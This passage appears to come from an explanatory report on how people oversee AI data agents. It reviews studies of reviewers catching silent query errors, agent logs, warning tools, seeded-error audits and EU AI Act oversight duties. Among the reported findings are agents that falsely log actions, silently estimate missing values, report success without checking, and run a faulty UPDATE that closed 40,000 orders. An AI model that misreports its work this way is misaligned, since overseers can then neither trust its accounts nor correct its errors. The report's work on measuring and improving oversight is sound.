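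The functions were small enough to resemble steps in a data query. In the attendance task, the code removed duplicate check-ins by member instead of by member and class, so anyone who attended two classes was missing from one of them. Three of 12 people caught this mistake. In the equipment task, the code kept each machine's first reading instead of its latest, and four of 12 caught it. A SQL query can easily contain either mistake, so these results apply to data work better than those of most coding studies.

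The average catch rate of 39% generalizes less well. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of errors could have produced a very different average. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

### Tests that a wrong query would fail

The billing task shows what relevant checking looks like. The function had to calculate each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. A refund should reduce the total, and a cancelled charge should not count at all. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some invented amounts, three possible tests come out like this:

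| Test | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 30 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | **0** | **50** |

Rerunning an example without a refund gives the same result with the correct and the faulty code. The test with a cancelled charge takes more thought, but it can't reveal this error either. The error shows up only in a test with a refund. A refund equal to the charge makes the right answer obvious, because the member should owe nothing, whereas with a refund of 20 the reviewer has to work out that the total should be 30. Nine of 12 people caught this error, the best result of the six tasks.

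A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a query has a 30% chance of being wrong. If a wrong query would pass a test just as easily as a correct one, passing leaves the chance at 30%. Now suppose that a correct query always passes but a wrong one passes only 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the query is wrong is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%.

The retailer's analyst usually can't add an invented refund to the data warehouse, but they can ask for the same calculation on a real order whose answer they know:

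- An order with a full refund should contribute zero to net revenue.
- An order with two shipments should count once.
- A customer who changed segment on 1 October should appear under the segment that the analyst intended.

The reviewer doesn't need SQL for any of these tests, but the agent has to run the original query with one extra filter. If it writes a new query for the test, it may get the single order right while the mistake stays in the report. Software can prevent this by adding the filter to the original query automatically.

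The analyst also has to notice when a test fails. In five of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, people had output that exposed the error but didn't realise it. Writing down the expected result before running the test should help, though this wasn't part of the experiment.

### Confidence, effort and skill

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the final code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed or failed to fix a silent error, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had not. A manager would therefore learn almost nothing about whether an analyst had fixed such an error by asking how confident the analyst was.

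Asking how thoroughly someone checked is somewhat more useful, provided the manager compares the answer with that person's usual one. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed another. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the error. Comparing different people's ratings didn't work, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do.

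Participants also spent longer on the errors they resolved, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they didn't. They must have spent some of that time fixing the errors, so this is weaker evidence for slow reviewing than it seems. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. A system that measures oversight by counting clicks could easily rate the best reviewers as inactive.

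Python skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction is as expected. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who seldom did.

After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions, the share of silent errors they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks were relevant and they recognised more of the errors, although they checked about as often as before (92% of tasks, then 91%). Every participant saw their results, so practice alone might explain part of the gain.

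A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could be consistent with one success being enough to restore people's trust, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the order of the tasks affected which errors they met. Across all tasks, people caught 39% of silent errors before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. The retailer shouldn't rely on occasional error messages to keep its analysts alert.

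### Reading the agent's log

An agent may take dozens of steps to answer a data question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review a record of such steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, looked things up on websites and logged its actions with explanations and screenshots.

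In the first study, one of the three tasks people did with the agent was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. A data agent that fills a gap in a table with an estimate would create the same problem.

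The log could also be false. In another task, the agent recorded that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. A reviewer who wants to know what happened to the orders table should therefore check the table or the database's own log, as well as the agent's account.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A "citation" version gave a short explanation with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. People saw each type of summary on different tasks, which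 may explain some of the difference.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is perhaps more informative than these percentages. A reasonable process can still contain one bad step, and a summary tends to hide it. At the retailer, the summary "find the orders, subtract the refunds, group by segment" describes both a correct query and one that counts order 1 twice.

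For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are derived from the published percentages and averages.

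| | Standard log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People rejected no more wrong answers with the new interface than with the standard log. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the standard log. People found errors faster with the new interface, but with so few participants the true effect on time could be zero. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which is a risk for a company that relies on their judgement.

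The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's log, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many of them redid the task in the browser, which could have hidden a real difference between the two interfaces. Few analysts could do the same with a data warehouse, so the interface might help or hinder them more.

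### Warnings attached to steps

A second model can also read the log and point out suspicious steps. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that clean data and train prediction models. An earlier tool by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) let users edit an agent's plan and assumptions. *MUSE* adds warnings while the agent works and a button that suggests ways to repair a suspicious step.

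It looks for 20 types of problem. These are some that could occur at the retailer:

| Type of suspicious step | Example |
|---|---|
| Suspicious join | Joining orders to shipments without checking for repeated orders |
| Aggressive data removal | Deleting every row with a blank, including all orders without a refund |
| Unverified schema assumption | Using "order_id" for a list whose column is "order_no" |
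| Missing data not inspected | Adding up amounts without counting the blanks |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | Announcing a filter for last quarter and then leaving it out |
| Insufficient verification | Reporting success without looking at the result |

Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people in three groups of five. The first group saw the agent's raw log. The second used a version of DiLLS, an existing tool that summarises an agent's behaviour in layers. The researchers had added the same kind of warnings to DiLLS as MUSE has, but no way to repair a step in place. The third group used MUSE. Everyone had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. The researchers then examined whether the agent had prepared the data and evaluated the model properly.

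| | Raw log | DiLLS with warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, of 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings fixed, on average | No warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

The sample is very small. Two people account for four of the five failures with the raw log, and all seven failures in the study happened in sessions that used the full 30 minutes. The success rates may therefore reflect the time limit more than people's ability to notice mistakes.

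The difference in repairs is more convincing because both groups received the same kind of warnings. People made more than three times as many repairs when they could make them on the spot. But this didn't raise the success rate, perhaps because many of the warnings were about minor matters. Chen and colleagues don't report how many warnings were correct, or how many mistakes the system missed.

Participants' confidence was more closely related to the interface they used than to whether they succeeded. The DiLLS group succeeded as often as the MUSE group but had the lowest confidence of the three groups. People with the raw log were fairly confident but failed half the time.

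Participants also rarely acted on the warnings that may matter most for databases, those about what the data meant or how it was structured. They asked for only two revisions in response to these warnings, compared with seven for warnings about methods, such as testing a prediction model on a single split of the data. Yet unverified assumptions about columns and tables accounted for 56% of the mistakes that the system flagged. A warning about method usually comes with an obvious fix, whereas judging whether "order_id" is the right column requires knowing the table. The faulty UPDATE that closed all 40,000 orders contained this kind of assumption, so people might well have ignored a warning about it.

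### When to interrupt a running agent

A person watching the agent work could stop it at the first mistake, but agents often correct themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 records of agents using websites, documents, spreadsheets and other desktop software. Two models marked the errors in each record, and three researchers verified the marks.

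The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on tasks with desktop and browser applications, and a different agent recovered from 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the first set and three on the second, but the slowest took 78.

Given these figures, it is reasonable to wait a couple of steps for the agent to fix an error, but after that it will probably not recover on its own. Of 100 errors on the first set of tasks, the agent would fix about 55, at least half of them within two steps. At most 73 errors would then remain, and the agent would fix at most 28 of those, or 38%.

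Agents did no better when they recovered from only some errors than when they recovered from none. They completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so this doesn't prove that recovery caused the success.

Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would fix it. The system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would not fix, depending on the model that ran the agent, and about 70% of its alarms were right. They didn't test whether interrupting the agent at those points would have improved the results.

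The findings apply to only some of a data agent's mistakes. An agent that types a city into the wrong field of a web page can see the mistake on the next screen. A data agent gets no such signal from a silent error, such as forgetting a refunds table, so waiting for it to correct itself is unlikely to help. Recovery rates in ReInBench also differed a lot between the models tested, which dated from 2025 and early 2026. On the same kind of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

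The harm from waiting also depends on the step. Letting the agent take two more steps after a wrong SELECT does little harm, but after a wrong UPDATE on the live orders table, those steps could spread the damage to other tables.

### Review practices that follow from this

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the most common weakness was checking without a particular risk in mind. The retailer's data team can keep a set of known cases by choosing a dozen awkward records, such as a fully refunded order, an order with two shipments and a customer who changed segment, and writing down the right result for each. An analyst can then run a new query on the relevant records before using it. The team will need to add cases as it discovers new kinds of mistakes.

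**Each part of the review should go to someone who can judge it.** Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws even with a faithful explanation, a warning and a bonus, so an analyst's approval is weak evidence that the method is right. The analyst can confirm the period, the purpose and the results of the known cases. If a figure will decide a budget, someone on the data team should also read the query, because programming skill was associated with finding more of the planted errors. The same person should receive the warnings about columns and tables, which MUSE's users left alone.

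**The interface should show the agent's steps and assumptions, and tick a requirement only when software has tested it.** In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, separate steps helped people notice the untested prices, and people found the list of assumptions useful. If the agent reports that it subtracted the refunds but no software has tested this, the interface should mark that requirement as unverified.

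**The software should show the repair next to the warning.** In the MUSE study, people fixed an average of 2.8 warnings with this design and 0.8 without it, with five people in each group. After a repair, the software should rerun the known cases, because a quick fix may introduce another mistake.

**A record of the test is more useful than a record of the reviewer's confidence.** Most of the missed errors got past reviewers who were highly confident. A note such as "order 10021, full refund, expected 0, got 0" lets a colleague judge whether the test could have exposed a mistake, unlike "Checked, looks fine."

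Telling reviewers which errors they missed can help them catch more. Participants resolved more of the silent errors after they saw their earlier results. Analysts rarely get this feedback because most silent errors go unnoticed. The data team may have to create it by planting known mistakes.

A reviewer can give the agent two or three steps to correct a visible failure while it is reading data or working on a copy, because waiting does little harm. If the agent is about to change shared data, the reviewer should stop it at once.

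Analysts may dislike some of these measures. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites an experiment in which prompting people to think more deliberately reduced their overreliance on AI, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. The retailer should therefore choose the review tools that help people catch the most mistakes, even if other tools are more popular.

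## Measuring how many errors the checks catch

The retailer can't learn from daily use how well its checks work, because a silent error that passes all of them looks just like a correct answer. To find out, the data team has to know which queries were wrong, including those that no check stopped.

### Catch rate, false blocks and remaining errors

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 queries in a month, and experts later work out which were right:

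| | The check stops it | The check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct queries | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The checks catch 60 of 100 wrong queries, a catch rate of 60%, and block 45 of 900 correct ones, a false-block rate of 5%. The 40 wrong queries they miss account for 4.5% of the 895 answers that analysts receive. The same definitions work for actions if "wrong" includes unsafe or forbidden actions.

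The number of remaining errors also depends on the agent. If a better model makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 queries, the same check will miss about eight, and the team could easily credit the check with an improvement that came from the model.

As with approval prompts, neither the approval rate (here 89.5%) nor the number of blocks (105) measures the catch rate, because a check that stopped queries at random could produce the same numbers. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block by the automated reviewer, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". The figure shows how often sessions include a block, but not whether what the reviewer blocked was dangerous.

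A warning should count as a catch only if someone or something then stops or corrects the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents share a task. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next step but kept the false belief behind it.

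### What the log must hold

To judge an old answer, a reviewer has to be able to repeat the work that led to it. The log therefore needs at least these items:

| Item | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Who asked, when, and in what words | An analyst in sales, 1 October, "net revenue by customer segment for last quarter" |
| The interpretation | July to September, refunds by order date, current segment |
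| The version of the data | The warehouse as it stood at 9:00 on 1 October |
| The query and its results | The full SQL, the row counts after each join, and the final table |
| The permissions used | The analyst's own access, with no row filters |
| Each decision and its maker | Automated reviewer: allowed. Analyst: chose refunds by order date |
| The software versions | The model, its instructions, the semantic layer and each check |

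The version of the data is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent correctly reports 160 on 1 October, and the retailer records the refund of 20 on 5 October. Anyone who reruns the same query on 6 October will get 140 and may wrongly conclude that the agent made a mistake.

The log should also include the early steps, because many errors begin there. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. A log of only the final query would have lost this evidence. These figures are rough because a language model made the judgements, and nobody has yet measured how often people agree with them. The tasks were also web research and programming, not database work.

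Software outside the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work can be false. The log will contain query results, so it needs access restrictions as strict as those on the data.

The software versions determine whether an old measurement still applies. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, and they give a rule for each kind of change. If a company changes only its target, such as the error rate it will accept, it can recalculate from the old records. If it changes its definition of a correct answer, it can rescore them, provided they contain everything the new definition needs. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work, it has to run the test again.

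### Audits with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the team inserts on purpose to test a check. The retailer could run an audit like this:

1. The team takes 40 past requests for which it has correct queries.
2. An engineer puts one mistake into each query, such as leaving out the refunds table or joining the shipments table without removing repeated orders.
3. The team mixes these queries with correct ones and sends them all through the check as ordinary work.
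4. Software holds back the seeded answers, so that none of them reaches a real report.
5. The team counts how many seeded errors the check stopped and how many correct queries it blocked.

If the check stops 30 of the 40 errors, the measured catch rate is 75%. The true rate could be quite different, because another 40 errors would have given a somewhat different result. A common formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

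(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, it gives about 60% to 86%. If the next audit finds 26 of 40, or 65%, the difference could easily be chance, so the team shouldn't conclude that its reviewers have become careless. With 120 of 160, the range narrows to about 68% to 81%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many errors.

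The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Testing the checks on 40 copies of the same forgotten join is closer to running one test than 40. Chatrath and colleagues similarly don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases.

Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The interval doesn't account for this, and adding more seeds won't fix it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that injected faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. An audit seeded mostly with explicit errors would therefore overstate how well a check finds plausible wrong values. The best seeds are copies of mistakes the company has already found in its own work, although these leave out the kinds nobody has noticed yet.

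Seeded errors should also be rare when the audit tests people, because a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes will look harder than usual. This makes audits of people slow. If one query in 50 contains a seeded error, the team needs 2,000 reviews to see how reviewers handle 40 seeded errors.

A team that uses an audit to improve a check needs new errors to measure the improvement. Chatrath and colleagues chose their rules for human review on half of their cases and tested them on the other half. Of the rules that only just met the target on the first half, 46% passed a strict test on the second. When they required a margin of five percentage points on the first half, 95% passed. A data team that adjusts its tests until they catch all 40 seeded errors and then reports a catch rate of 100% will likewise overstate how well the tests catch new errors.

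### Random samples of real work

A random sample measures the errors that the agent actually makes. Meta's daily evaluation of its access agents, for example, uses past requests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, reports that some of the interviewed teams have a model score its confidence in each output. They send experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, a team would never find the errors in high-confidence outputs.

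In the example with 1,000 queries, the retailer wouldn't know at first that 40 errors remained. It could have an expert examine all 105 blocked queries and a random 300 of the 895 that went through. The expert would find that 60 of the blocked queries were wrong. Suppose 13 of the 300 are also wrong. That is 4.3%, so about 39 of the 895 are probably wrong, and the estimated catch rate is 60 / (60 + 39), or 61%. The 95% range for the 4.3% runs from about 2.5% to 7.3%, which gives a range of 48% to 72% for the catch rate.

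This range is wide for 405 expert reviews, and it gets wider as errors become rarer. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about 74% of the time. Seeding errors is then the only practical way to measure the catch rate, though the sample still gives an upper limit on how many errors remain.

The expert can also miss errors. In the coding experiment *Looks Fine to Me*, people resolved only 39% of silent errors. An expert who found half of the errors in the sample would report about half the true error rate, making the check look better than it is. The team can test its experts by seeding the sample with a few known errors.

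### What a second check adds

Suppose 100 queries are wrong, and the first check alone would catch 60 of them and the second alone would catch 40. The number that get past both checks depends on how many of the same errors they would each catch.

| Overlap | Caught by the second check alone | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None: the second catches exactly what the first misses | 40 | 0 |
| Independent: the second catches 40% of whatever the first misses | 16 | 24 |
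| Complete: the second catches only errors that the first also catches | 0 | 40 |

If one check catches 60% of errors and another catches 40%, and their misses are independent, as is usually assumed, the share of errors that gets past both is (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24. But two models that rely on the same faulty column description will often miss the same errors, so a comparison with the ledger may add more catches than a second model, even if its own catch rate is lower. When the team runs a seeded audit, it should record which errors each check caught, not just how many.

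Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers makes it possible to calculate the overlap between people and an automated reviewer. Anthropic published the totals and the numbers that only one side stopped, and the rest follow by subtraction:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

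The reviewer missed 116 commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all commands, so if their misses were independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught six, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

The reviewer caught 937 of 1,053 errors (89.0%), the testers caught 13.6%, and together they caught 943 (89.6%). If their misses had been independent, the combined rate would still have been only about 90.5%, so adding the testers helped little mainly because they caught so few errors.

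This is a calculation from published counts, not a test of people and a reviewer working together. People might pay even less attention if they know a reviewer has already checked a command, or more if they see only a few prompts a day.

False blocks also add up across checks. If either of two checks can stop a query, and each wrongly stops 5% of correct queries, together they stop between 5% and 10% of correct queries. A second check can therefore add many interruptions even if it catches almost no additional errors.

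### The cost of human review

Having people review everything would remove the need to choose what to check, but also much of the reason for using an agent. Chatrath and colleagues measured how much review different agents need to reach the same reliability. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases with confidence below a threshold went to a human reviewer.

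The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases that nobody reviews, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues set h at 90%. They required the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on R to be at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
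| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on unreviewed cases (calculated from the rows above) | 78% | 84% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its confidence predicts less reliably which answers are wrong. If a data team handled 1,000 requests a month and each review took 15 minutes, the team would spend 98 hours a month on review with GPT-5.4 and 74 with the other system.

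The exact size of the gap is less reliable than the general point, because some systems report only a few different confidence levels and their thresholds can't be adjusted finely. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

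The larger weakness is that nobody measured the 90%. If the agent were right on half of the reviewed cases and reviewers corrected 39% of the rest, as people did with silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me*, only about 70% of the reviewed cases would end up right. By Chatrath and colleagues' calculation, that would still be enough for Sonnet 5's threshold to meet the target, which requires at least 68%, but not for GPT-5.4's, which requires 81%.

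Reviewer accuracy, h, also limits what review can achieve. With h at 90%, no system could exceed 90% reliability, and reaching a target of 85% already meant reviewing more than 90% of cases. A finance team is unlikely to accept 85% for its revenue figures. For data work, the method also needs a better signal than the model's stated confidence, since GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence was at least 90% for nearly all of its revised SQL queries. Checking whether independently written queries agree, or whether the result matches the ledger, might work better.

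Companies rely heavily on human review. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human review, and 52% used a model as a judge. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Wang and colleagues cite this study and *READY or Not* to argue that oversight depends on the reviewers' workload and on the evidence they receive.

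The survey shows how common review is, but not how many errors it catches. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers, so most of them probably couldn't have calculated a catch rate. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025, so the typical number of steps may well be higher now.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

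Human oversight will also be a legal duty for some data agents under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override, reverse or disregard its outputs. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

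Whether a data agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure among its examples of the Act's high-risk uses. An agent that reports net revenue by segment would not normally fall under any of these. The duties would probably apply if the retailer's human resources team used the same agent to rank job applicants, or if its finance team used it to score which private customers may pay in instalments. A company that gives everyone a general data agent therefore needs to know what people ask it for, and it can also use the log to find out.

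These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to FEDIL, the postponed duties include automatic logging as well as human oversight. One duty already covers ordinary data agents too. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that companies providing or using AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

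The oversight duties haven't started, so nobody can have measured yet whether they make people catch more errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that rules that require oversight largely leave open whether people can realistically carry it out at each decision.

The indirect evidence supports them particularly on awareness, since neither the warning in Virk and Liu's experiment nor knowledge of past problems in Wu and colleagues' survey seemed to make people check carefully. Neither study tested the training a company might give to comply with the Act, and good training could do more than a warning.

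Asking reviewers to make their own estimate before they see the agent's answer may help more than telling them about the bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The retailer could have reviewers write down a rough figure for net revenue first. It could then run the same kind of seeded audit with and without this step, and keep the step only if reviewers catch more errors with it.
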